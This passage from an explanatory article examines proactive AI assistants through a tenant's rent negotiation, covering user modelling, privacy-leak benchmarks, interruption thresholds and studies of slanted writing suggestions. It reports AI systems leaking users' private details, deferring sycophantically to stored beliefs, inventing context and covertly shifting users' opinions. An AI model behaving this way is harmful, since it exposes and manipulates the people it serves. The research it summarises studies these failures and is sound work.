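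Other people's words can also end up in the user model by accident. When the fictional users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", the share of details Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. A landlord who writes "please remember that I was flexible last year" might add his version of events to Ana's profile.

### Predicting what someone will say

Samaradivakara and colleagues used the smartwatch recordings to study whether a model could predict how a person would respond in a new conversation from their past ones. They tried to predict what the reply would do, such as deflect a question, give advice or agree, rather than its exact words.

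The method turns the recordings into rules, each with a situation, a behaviour and an exception. One such rule is that a user tends to deflect when challenged by an authority figure, but not by a peer. The software counts the occasions that support or contradict each rule, and keeps updating it. When a new conversation begins, the software picks the rules that fit the situation and gives them to the model along with what people have said so far.

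GPT-5 then scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for how well it matched a description of what the person did. The average was 0.597 with the rules, 0.502 with the current conversation plus the person's raw transcripts, and 0.463 with the current conversation alone. When the researchers swapped in the rules of another participant chosen at random, the score fell to 0.460, about the same as with no history. This shows that the rules capture something about the particular person, not just about people in general. Forty human raters also preferred the rule-based predictions, ranking them first of four methods in 43% of comparisons.

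The scores give credit for partial matches, so they don't mean that the system was right 60% of the time. They also varied a lot between situations, and for one participant the rules made predictions worse. Still, ten days or less of recordings produced a measurable advantage, and an assistant on someone's phone would have years of messages.

Participants also reviewed the rules and flagged 114 that described habits they wanted to change. For example, one person always agreed with their supervisor, even when they had a view of their own. When these rules applied, the predictions scored 0.858. Part of that advantage comes from selection, since participants could flag only patterns the method had already found. But people are plausibly easiest to predict when they act out of habit, including habits they regret.

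Suppose an assistant's model of a user, Ana, contains the rule that she gives in when someone sets a deadline. The assistant could put "accept" first because she would probably choose it, or it could remind her that she has regretted giving in before. The prediction supports both equally well, because it describes what Ana tends to do, not what she wants. An assistant that treats the two as the same will help her repeat her mistakes.

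### What other people know and want

Ana's assistant has no user model of the landlord, or at most a sparse one, so it has to infer his aims from a few emails. Psychologists call the ability to track what other people believe and want "theory of mind". The classic test for children uses a story in which someone holds a false belief, such as thinking that a bag of popcorn contains chocolate because it is labelled "chocolate".

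According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many of these stories as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, then showed that such successes could be fragile. When he made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered that they expected chocolate. Those models are now several generations old, and more recent evidence is mixed. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character could be expected to know. *DialToM* (2026) describes two recent tests in which leading models identified what people believed but failed to use those beliefs when predicting what the people would do.

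An assistant with this weakness might correctly answer that the landlord doesn't know about the friend's text and then draft a reply that refers to "the price we discussed".

Researchers still disagree about whether any of this amounts to theory of mind. For practical purposes, an assistant understands a conversation if its output fits what the people involved meant and knew, and changes appropriately when the facts change. The software doesn't have to experience anything or reason about minds the way people do. This kind of understanding is easy to test. If the friend's text had said 1,400 instead of 1,230, the assistant should stop using the flat next door as an argument for a lower rent. If it still proposes 1,250 for the same reason, it was producing a typical reply to a rent increase and had not understood much.

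### Mood

The makers of some software also claim it can detect how people feel from their faces, voices or choice of words. In the smartwatch study, emotion was one of the labels on a conversation, and the rules could refer to it. This feature is attractive for an assistant in a pair of glasses because a warning that the landlord sounds annoyed might stop Ana from pushing too hard.

Scientists disagree about whether outward signs reveal feelings reliably enough. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and concluded that it didn't support inferring feelings from faces. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time, and they also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache. On the other side, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues analysed six million videos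 from 144 countries and reported in 2021 that particular expressions tend to occur in similar situations around the world. Cowen later founded Hume AI, which sells software that analyses emotion in speech.

The two findings are compatible. An expression can be more common at weddings than at funerals everywhere and still be weak evidence of what one man feels during one phone call. An assistant needs to know what that man feels. It might do better to report what it can observe, such as the landlord raising his voice, and leave the interpretation to Ana, who has met him.

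The European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025. Lawmakers cited the weak scientific basis for such systems and the power that employers and schools have over workers and students. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety purposes, but the European Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly, so an employer can't justify monitoring staff for stress or burnout by calling it a health measure. The ban doesn't cover systems that detect whether a pilot or driver is tired, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

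The Commission interprets the ban as applying to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover software that labels an email's author irritated based only on the text. A call centre may analyse whether its customers sound angry, but not whether its employees do. The ban doesn't cover Ana's talks with her landlord because they take place neither at work nor at school. If she wore the same glasses to a meeting with her manager, it might apply, because its wording doesn't depend on who is reading whose emotions. Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition from biometric data but classes it as high-risk.

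### What may be said to whom

Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, introduced above, also gives a way to judge what an assistant writes. She describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which people share it. Changing one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Ana can tell her friend that she couldn't afford to move, but if her assistant tells the landlord the same thing, she loses most of her bargaining power.

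Researchers measure this by specifying the people, the information and the task, deciding in advance which details are inappropriate to share, and counting how often a model shares them. ConfAIde, an early test, used both questions about privacy norms and tasks that required models to respect those norms. PrivacyLens had the model act as an agent with access to someone's files and checked, for example, whether it told a manager about an employee's job-search meeting. In both tests, models could state a norm and then break it.

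CIMemories, from late 2025, added long-term memory. It pairs invented user profiles with tasks, such as an email to a landlord (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026), and labels which details suit each task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models of the time had violation rates of up to 69%. Leaks also accumulate. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had inappropriately revealed about 26% of the details after 48 tasks, so a low risk per message can become a high risk over a year of messages.

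Group chats make this harder because a reply has to suit everyone who will read it. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) gave models private information about one employee and had them answer a colleague's question in front of the team. GPT-5.5 revealed something private in 49% of 562 conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. In a separate comparison, the researchers told the models who should not learn the information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of cases when one person would see the reply and in 27% when the group would. Small models that can run on a user's own device did worse, and most leaked in more than half of the group chats. Keeping the data on Ana's phone would protect it from the provider, but the weaker model might be more likely to reveal it to the landlord.

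The newest models rarely state a secret outright if they have been told to be careful. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested in *InferPriv* whether they give it away by implication. The assistants they tested handled routine requests, such as booking a hotel, for users whose stored memories revealed a health condition, a religion or money trouble. If an assistant asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, a colleague arranging the trip could easily guess that the user has diabetes, even though the reply doesn't mention it. The researchers had another model guess the secret from each reply, and they subtracted the guesses it also got right when the memories contained no secret.

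| Model | Stated outright | Guessed | Stated outright, told not to overshare | Guessed, told not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

These figures are deliberately pessimistic, because the model wrote five replies to each request and a single revealing reply counted as a leak. Setting the model to reason for longer barely reduced the guessing.

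One phrase that revealed a low income was "works best for my budget". Ana's assistant could easily put those words before the figure of 1,250. She might be happy with that, since tenants often mention their budget when they negotiate, or she might not notice what the landlord could learn from it about her alternatives.

Her case also shows a weakness in the tests, since someone has to decide what counts as inappropriate. Ruzzetti and colleagues treated any disclosure of private information as a leak because their invented users had expressed no preferences. Real users' preferences can be surprising. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users who gave more weight to safeguards such as anonymisation than to whether the recipient was trustworthy. The scores are therefore good evidence that models disclose private information unnecessarily, but weaker evidence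 of how often users would mind.

### Missing, invented and misplaced context

An assistant may misunderstand a conversation because it lacks a relevant fact, makes one up, or uses a true fact where it doesn't apply. Ana would need a different remedy for each.

When the assistant lacks context, it gives generic advice. For example, it might suggest a counter-offer without having seen a relevant text from the user's friend. Giving the assistant more access and a better memory helps.

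Invented context is harder to spot because it looks like knowledge. The assistant might write that the flat next door is the same size as Ana's, which nobody has said. Even correct answers can lack support. In the test by Tao and colleagues, 9.3% of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol got right from its own notes had no support in the notes it had retrieved. Meta blamed invention for many of Muse's stray messages, and the recipients had no way to check them. Showing sources helps, although more access doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant displayed the friend's text next to the 1,250, Ana could see where the figure came from, and if it displayed no source, she would know to be suspicious.

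Misplaced context is true, so checking its source doesn't reveal the problem. The leaks to landlords and colleagues are examples, but misplaced context can also distort advice that only the user sees. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether stored memories affect answers to which they are irrelevant. One form of this is memory-induced sycophancy, in which the model defers to a user's recorded beliefs or identity on a question that has a neutral answer. If Ana's profile says that she believes landlords are usually fair, and she asks whether 1,320 is high for the area, the assistant might reassure her instead of comparing prices.

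The remedies for missing and misplaced context conflict, because every extra message the assistant can read is one more that it can use in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out memories that a task doesn't need before the model starts writing, but that requires the filter to identify what is relevant, which memory systems already do poorly. The strictest instructions that Ruzzetti and colleagues tried cut GPT-5.5's leaks from 49% to 9%, but they also reduced the share of its replies that used the employee's actual needs and preferences from 82% to 66%. An assistant that cautious might keep Ana's finances from the landlord but also leave out the price next door.

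## How it decides when to speak and what to suggest

Once the assistant has connected the landlord's email with the friend's text, it has to decide whether to show Ana anything, when to show it, and which replies to offer. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives the decision about whether to show anything a mathematical form that still fits today's products. Horvitz was working at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to add something to their calendar.

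### When an interruption is worth making

There are four possible outcomes, because the assistant either speaks or stays silent, and the user either wants help or doesn't. Let B be what she gains from help she wants, compared with silence, and let C be what she loses from help she doesn't want. If p is the probability that she wants help, speaking has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger whenever

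p > C / (B + C).

With B = 3 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.25, so the assistant should speak if there is more than a one-in-four chance that Ana wants help. Speaking can therefore be the right choice even if she doesn't want help most of the time, as long as a good suggestion helps her much more than a bad one bothers her.

Both values depend on the situation. If Ana is in the middle of a presentation, C might rise to 6, which raises the threshold to 0.67. If it's Friday afternoon and she still hasn't answered, B might rise to 9, which lowers the threshold to 0.1. Horvitz made the same two adjustments for users who were concentrating or in a hurry. He also found that people wanted more time with a long message before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long emails. Three good replies may still come too early if they appear while Ana is reading the landlord's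 second sentence.

LookOut could also ask the user whether she wanted help. Asking is less annoying than giving unwanted help, but less useful than giving wanted help right away. Asking is therefore best when the probability that she wants help is middling, and the system needs two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. Ana's assistant could do something similar by showing a small "reply ideas" label that she can tap or ignore.

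### Rare needs and false alarms

Estimating p in the formula is hard because people rarely want help. As an invented example, suppose the assistant could speak at 1,000 moments in Ana's day, and she would want help at 20 of them. If a detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly fires at 5% of the other 980, Ana gets 18 useful suggestions and 49 useless ones.

Nearly three-quarters of the suggestions the user sees are useless, even though the detector decided correctly whether to speak at about 95% of the moments. An assistant that never spoke would have been right at 98% of them, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether an assistant interrupts well.

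With B = 3 and C = 1, the 18 useful suggestions add 54 and the 49 useless ones subtract 49, so Ana is barely better off than with no assistant. Catching the two moments it missed would add only 6. Cutting wrong firings from 5% to 1% would spare her about 39 useless suggestions and so add about 39. For most users, then, a developer would do more good by reducing wrong firings than by catching more missed moments.

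### What sets it off

Another way to avoid false alarms is to let the user activate the assistant. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys assistants that listen to people's conversations without joining in, and describes four ways of activating them. An always-active assistant monitors everything and speaks whenever it predicts that speaking would help. A user-initiated one waits for a signal, such as a button press on a watch. A rule-based one switches on in set circumstances, such as during any meeting in the calendar. The fourth kind processes a recording after the conversation ends, as many note-taking products do.

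The survey cites a study by Zhu and two colleagues in which a user-initiated design was activated one-fifth as often as an always-active one. This could mean that four-fifths of the always-active suggestions were unnecessary, or that people failed to ask when help would have been useful. Zhu and Callison-Burch acknowledge this trade-off. Ana can't press a button to ask about a connection between two messages if she hasn't noticed it. For her, a rule such as "look for related messages when an email sets a deadline" might be a good compromise. Help after the event would also reach her in time.

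### How three prototypes decide

Researchers have published more detail than the large providers about how an assistant decides when to speak and what to suggest. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that whispers one to three words through a headset. A small model follows the transcript and, at each silence, predicts whether the wearer needs help. If so, it triggers a larger model, which either writes the words or stays silent. In 100 samples from recorded mock job interviews, the small model triggered the larger one 222 times, and the larger one made 101 suggestions. Both models had access to what the assistant had already whispered. A version of the small model without this information triggered 530 times because it kept offering the same help.

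In artificial test conversations, the small model's accuracy was above 93%, but only about three-quarters of its triggers came at the exact turn where help was needed. Counting triggers within one turn of the right place raised this to at least 90%. The researchers designed these conversations to include about four occasions for help in some 23 turns. Such occasions would be much rarer in Ana's day, so a larger share of the triggers would probably be false alarms.

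*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu et al., 2025) used smart glasses and a phone to follow what a person sees, hears and does. When the model predicts a need, two filters check its suggestion before the wearer sees it. One blocks suggestions about things the wearer only glanced at while walking past, and the other blocks near-repeats of recent suggestions. Without the filters, the system showed nearly twice as many reminders. Its overall score for detecting needs hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen little reason to include the filters.

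ChatMuse, a system for group conversations (Zhou, Alghofaili et al., 2026), has no separate model for deciding when to speak. A general language model receives the transcript, the emotion detected in each speaker's voice and a record of who is looking at whom. It returns a yes or no on whether to speak, along with up to 50 words of advice for the person wearing the headset. The answer was yes in 88% to 90% of cases. When it was no, the model's stated reasons were sensible, such as someone else being in the middle of making a point. But as Zhu and Callison-Burch note, developers build most AI agents on the assumption that somebody has already asked for help. A model built that way may need more than an instruction to learn when to stay silent.

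### What the user tests found

The strongest result is about speed. Chen and colleagues gave 15 people a few minutes to memorise a text and then questioned them about it in conversation. They answered 37% of the questions correctly without help, 87% when the assistant whispered help, and 89% when they had to ask a chatbot for it. They took 3.3 seconds to start answering without help, 4.9 with the whispers and 13.4 with the chatbot. They rated the chatbot as much more disruptive than the whispers, at 4.7 out of 5 against 2.4. The test shows that unrequested help can fit into a live conversation. It is weaker evidence that the assistant stays silent when it should, because two of the three questions in each conversation were deliberately difficult and help was nearly always welcome. The questions also had known answers, unlike the question of what Ana should offer her landlord.

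For ProAgent, 20 volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life and marked when they would have accepted help. They later rated suggestions generated from such recordings. More than 85% approved of the timing, 75% said the suggestions were not intrusive, and 85% said they would use the system daily. However, rating a suggestion afterwards is different from being interrupted by it while busy, and C is meant to capture the burden of that interruption. The volunteers also disliked being asked whether they needed help, and preferred a concrete fact such as a bus time. This is a problem for Horvitz's middle option of asking the user, since a question that feels like an interruption saves the user very little.

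Their answers also leave it unclear what counts as wanting help. Yang and colleagues point out that someone may not mark a moment as a good time for a reminder to get up and move, yet welcome the reminder when they see it. If Ana would have said no in advance but is grateful afterwards, p depends on when someone asks her.

In the ChatMuse study, 18 people talked in small groups, with one person in each group wearing the headset. Most found the advice helpful, but one wearer complained that it changed too often, and another worried when none appeared. Questionnaire scores for workload and usability did not differ significantly with or without the advice. Some of the people without headsets could barely tell that their partner had help, but others described a partner as "less genuine" or as "giving a speech". All three studies were small, and none followed people through weeks of use, when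 useless suggestions would start to irritate them.

### Which replies appear, and in what order

Once the assistant decides to speak, it has to choose what to suggest. A language model can write dozens of replies to the landlord, but Ana's screen has room for three. Anjuli Kannan and colleagues at Google described in 2016 how their Smart Reply feature for email made this choice. It scored possible replies by how likely they were as responses to the message, then removed any that meant much the same as a higher-scoring one. The model strongly favoured positive replies, so the engineers added a rule that replaced the third suggestion with a negative one if all three would otherwise have been agreeable.

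Without a rule like Google's, all three of Ana's suggested replies might accept the increase in slightly different words. But a filter that removes replies with similar meanings might treat an offer of 1,230 as a repeat of the offer of 1,250 and drop it. Ana would then see accept, propose 1,250, or wait, and wouldn't be told that there had been a fourth reply. If the landlord would have agreed to 1,230, the missing option would cost her 240 a year.

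Defaults can have large effects. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a US company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among employees who had to sign up. A 2019 analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found a substantial average effect, though it varied widely. The effect was larger when people took the default as a recommendation, which is a natural way to read a draft from an assistant. Ana's situation differs in that she has to send something, while employees are enrolled in the retirement plan if they do nothing. The two are most similar if the assistant puts one reply in the text box, ready to send, and leaves the other two behind a button.

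The order of suggestions also matters, mostly because it affects which ones people notice. Raluca Ursu (2018) analysed an experiment in which the travel site Expedia listed hotels in random order. People clicked more often on hotels near the top, but once they had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. Ana can easily read three short replies, so their order probably matters less to her than which replies are on the list.

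An assistant can show fewer options when the conversation moves faster. It can display three replies to an email on a screen, but if it whispers two words through a headset, it makes the selection itself. If Ana heard "offer 1,250" during a call, she would have no other options to compare it with. "Next door 1,230" would be just as short but would leave the decision to her.

In *ARbiter*, Méndez and Satkowski (2025) propose an interface for smart glasses that borrows the dialogue menus of video games. The wearer sees several things to say, each with a percentage for how likely it is to have the desired effect. They have not tested it with users, and they worry about AI coming to "dictate" conversations. The percentages would depend heavily on which effect the software treated as the desired one. If Ana wants to avoid an argument, "accept" might score 95%, but if she wants to pay less, the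 same reply should score zero. The percentages would look objective, but the wearer would not see which effect the software had chosen.

### Who decides what counts as a benefit

The intervention rule has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide what B and C measure. Ana would count a suggestion as beneficial if she was glad to have it. Her provider can't observe that directly, so it may count a notification as a success when she opens it, even though people also open notifications to find out what they are.

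Suppose Ana opens every notification she wants and one in five of those she doesn't. The provider counts each opened notification as a success and uses the same values as before, 3 for a success and 1 for a failure, so the assistant speaks when the chance that she will open the notification exceeds 0.25. Because she opens some out of curiosity, this happens whenever the chance that she wants help exceeds about 0.06. By her own standard, the chance that she wants help should exceed 0.25 before the assistant speaks, so it will interrupt her for many things she would rather not hear about. The provider may not intend this, but it has less reason to correct it if it earns money from her attention.

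ChatMuse has a small version of this problem. It scores each piece of advice by how long the wearer looks at it, relative to the time an average adult would need to read it, and uses the scores to guide later advice. Zhou and colleagues concede that attention is not the same as usefulness, and a confusing sentence can hold someone's gaze as well as a helpful one. When the scores were in use, the wearers' words matched the advice significantly more closely in four of the six groups. But only two of the six wearers rated that version better on both the content of its advice and how readily it offered that advice.

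A provider sometimes has reason to make an assistant quieter than its user would like, because users who get too many interruptions may switch them off and each check of an inbox uses computing power. LookOut dealt with the disagreement by letting users set the values or the thresholds themselves. A setting for fewer or more messages is a simple version of this, although Ana can't tell from it what the provider is counting.

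The choice of replies is harder to correct in this way. If the provider counts every suggestion that Ana sends as a success, it will record that she was satisfied with 1,250, even if she would have preferred to offer 1,230 but wasn't given that option. The provider could learn more by sometimes varying the options, or by studying what she types when she ignores all three.

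## How suggestions change what people write and think

If Ana sends the reply that proposes 1,250, the suggestion may only have saved her some typing, or it may have changed what she wanted. Researchers have studied this mostly with writing assistants that complete a person's sentences, because software can log every suggestion and keystroke, and a survey can then record what the writer thinks.

### A writing assistant with a hidden slant

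In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the underlying model, GPT-3, to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people then judged which side each sentence supported.

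Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The slant was strongest in posts that took less than 160 seconds, so haste played a part, perhaps because people accepted suggestions to finish a paid task sooner. But people who spent four to six minutes writing still shifted about half as far. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

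In the survey afterwards, opinions had shifted too. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The differences in average opinion from those who wrote alone were small, at 0.22 standard deviations (d = 0.22) for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. If opinions followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the favourable group would have a better opinion of social media than a randomly chosen person who wrote alone about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

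Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose views the assistant's suggestions contradicted, 30% said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those whose views the suggestions matched.

The shift in the experiment might have come from reading the assistant's arguments rather than from writing with them, because the people who wrote alone saw none of those arguments. The researchers also asked participants about their earlier opinion only at the end, when the assistant could already have influenced their answers.

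### Writing with arguments compared with reading them

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch and Bhat, addressed both gaps. They registered their plans in advance for two experiments with 2,582 participants, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

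*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. People who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift.

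The opinions of the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions also shifted. This comparison is less secure because the researchers did not randomly assign people to accept nothing. However, Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the suggestions accepted fewer of them. If that happened here too, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the AI's position than average, which would have hidden a shift rather than created the appearance of one.

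In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants who had a biased assistant shifted towards its position, but the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped against misinformation.

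Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people with AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The warnings may have failed because they stated that the suggestions leaned one way without supplying the missing arguments. If Ana's screen showed "suggestions may be biased", she still wouldn't know that an offer of 1,230 had dropped off the list. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better next to each suggestion as it appears. That hasn't been shown yet, and for now a general disclaimer looks like weak protection.

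The experiments were not designed to show why opinions shift. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, or work out what they think by looking at what they wrote, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The third explanation best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, since they had read the arguments but had not put the assistant's words into their essays.

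### Judging a suggestion before having an idea

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process in *Reactive Writers*. They gave 19 people the social media task with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while showing a replay of each session. They also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, 829 of them with an assistant. Those logs came from the 2023 experiment, so they help to explain its result but don't independently confirm it.

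People usually begin writing by searching their memory for something to say. The suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often during this search. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Deciding whether to agree with a sentence is easier than thinking of one, and many people accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. One had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". After accepting a sentence, people often changed the wording or added an example from their own lives but kept the idea.

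Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One said, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Although they controlled each sentence, they had less control over which ideas they considered.

A suggestion could influence what people wrote about even when they rejected it, since some who disagreed wrote a counter-argument. In the logs, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. When the researchers counted only text that people typed themselves, the factor was 1.65. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, these factors would raise the share to about 50% and 29%, respectively.

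Those figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions continued what the writer had begun. Someone already writing about bullying would see more suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and also suggests that the assistant influenced what people wrote. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

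The suggestion could lead Ana to ask herself whether 1,250 is all right instead of what she wants to pay. She might then add a sentence about always having paid on time. The email would feel like her own, and much of it would be, but the figure would have come from the assistant.

Some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed rejected suggestions that didn't sound like their own writing. A feature that matches the user's style, such as Apple's latest Smart Reply, removes that reason to stop and think. The researchers cite earlier work in which suggestions in a writer's own voice increased the writer's feeling of control. Style matching could therefore make an assistant more pleasant to use and its influence harder to notice.

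Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This is good advice for someone who opens a chatbot, but a proactive suggestion may appear before the user has had any thoughts. A provider could solve this by hiding the three replies until Ana asks for them or has typed a first line. Bhat and colleagues similarly propose keeping suggestions at the cursor when the writer's direction is already clear, and moving those that could change the direction to the side of the screen.

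### Effects on the other person

The landlord reads what Ana sends, so her assistant can also affect how he sees her. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text. They randomly chose who could use suggested replies from Google's system. People sent 10.2% more messages per minute where suggestions were available. Suggested replies made up 14.3% of all messages.

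Afterwards, participants estimated how often their partner had used suggested replies. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative and more domineering they rated the partner, and the less close they felt. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use, where 1 would be a perfect match. Suspicion may not have caused the worse ratings, since someone who found a partner cold might have concluded that software was writing the messages.

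Actual use had the opposite effect. Partners rated people who used more suggested replies as more cooperative and felt closer to them. The suggestions also led partners to write more positively, even in messages they typed without help. The researchers had randomly assigned who had the suggestions, so they could separate the effect of using them from differences in who chose to use them.

*Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, suggests that people object less to the AI than to the impression that someone has avoided effort. If so, Ana's landlord would probably not care who drafted her email, but her friend might be hurt to learn that software wrote the thank-you for the tip about the flat next door.

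In a second experiment, 291 pairs were shown positive suggested replies, negative ones, Google's usual ones or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive ones or Google's did. When the researchers excluded the suggested replies that people had sent, the difference almost disappeared. Tone therefore changed because people used the replies, not because they saw them. This seems to conflict with the finding that opinions moved even in people who accepted no suggestions, but the suggestions in the two studies were very different. A short reply such as "sounds good" gives people little to think about if they ignore it, whereas a 24-word argument about the death penalty may stay in mind.

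Assistants can also improve a difficult conversation. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 people for online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In some pairs, a GPT-3 assistant occasionally intercepted one person's message and offered three other ways to phrase it. The rephrasings restated the partner's point, acknowledged their right to a different view, or made the message more polite. People accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 offers.

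Participants in these chats reported better conversations and more willingness to respect their opponents' views. The improvement was clearest for the partner of the person with the assistant. As the researchers had intended, views on gun policy didn't change. Jakesch's and Argyle's teams both used versions of GPT-3, but Jakesch's team told it to argue for a position, while Argyle's told it to keep the user's position unchanged. The results suggest that an assistant's effect on opinions depends heavily on its provider's instructions.

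The chat experiment also has limits. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to their full length, and participants answered the surveys right after the chat. Some may also have felt understood by a partner who had only picked a sentence from a list and didn't understand them any better, and it's unclear how much that feeling is worth.

It is also harder to make a message more polite without changing its substance when people negotiate. The rephrasings that people chose contained more hedges than their original messages. A hedge can leave room for disagreement in a discussion about guns, but it can make an offer sound less firm in a negotiation. If Ana's assistant turned "I can pay 1,250" into "I was hoping we might settle somewhere around 1,250", the landlord might like her more and ask for 1,290.

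### Writing that becomes more alike

Suggestions can also push many people towards writing alike, even if nobody intends it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Just over half received suggestions from GPT-4o, which the researchers did not instruct to favour either culture.

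The AI's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Indians mostly ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they wanted, but their descriptions still changed. Without AI, one person described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, and another described preparing biryani in the Malabar style. Essays written with suggestions tended instead to mention family gatherings, joy and rich flavours, details that weren't wrong but could describe festivals and dishes from almost anywhere.

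The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Indian writing moved further towards the usual American style than American writing did towards the Indian one. Essays also became more alike within each country.

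A simple program trained to tell the two groups apart was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, only slightly better than the 55% or so it would have reached by always answering "Indian". Fixing grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

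The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was small and the similarity test treated thousands of pairs of essays as separate evidence, although only 118 people wrote them. But this experiment is closer to commercial products than the ones about opinions, because nobody had slanted the suggestions. Each writer also had a good reason to use them, since Indians finished 35% faster with them and Americans 30% faster. The loss of variety is easy to miss because it appears only when someone compares many people's writing.

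In negotiations, similar wording matters less than similar decisions. If every tenant in Ana's building used the same assistant and it usually proposed a figure just above the cheapest comparable flat, the landlord would soon learn to predict their offers and could set his first demand accordingly. These experiments don't show whether suggestions make people's decisions more alike.

### From experiments to everyday use

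The opinion experiments show that suggestions can change what people think, but not how often commercial assistants do so. The researchers deliberately chose a strong slant, and in the 2023 experiment 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. Few providers would instruct a general assistant to be that one-sided about politics. But a slant can arise without such an instruction, as with the suggestions of pizza and Christmas, or the tendency of Google's early Smart Reply to suggest positive answers, which would have favored Ana's landlord.

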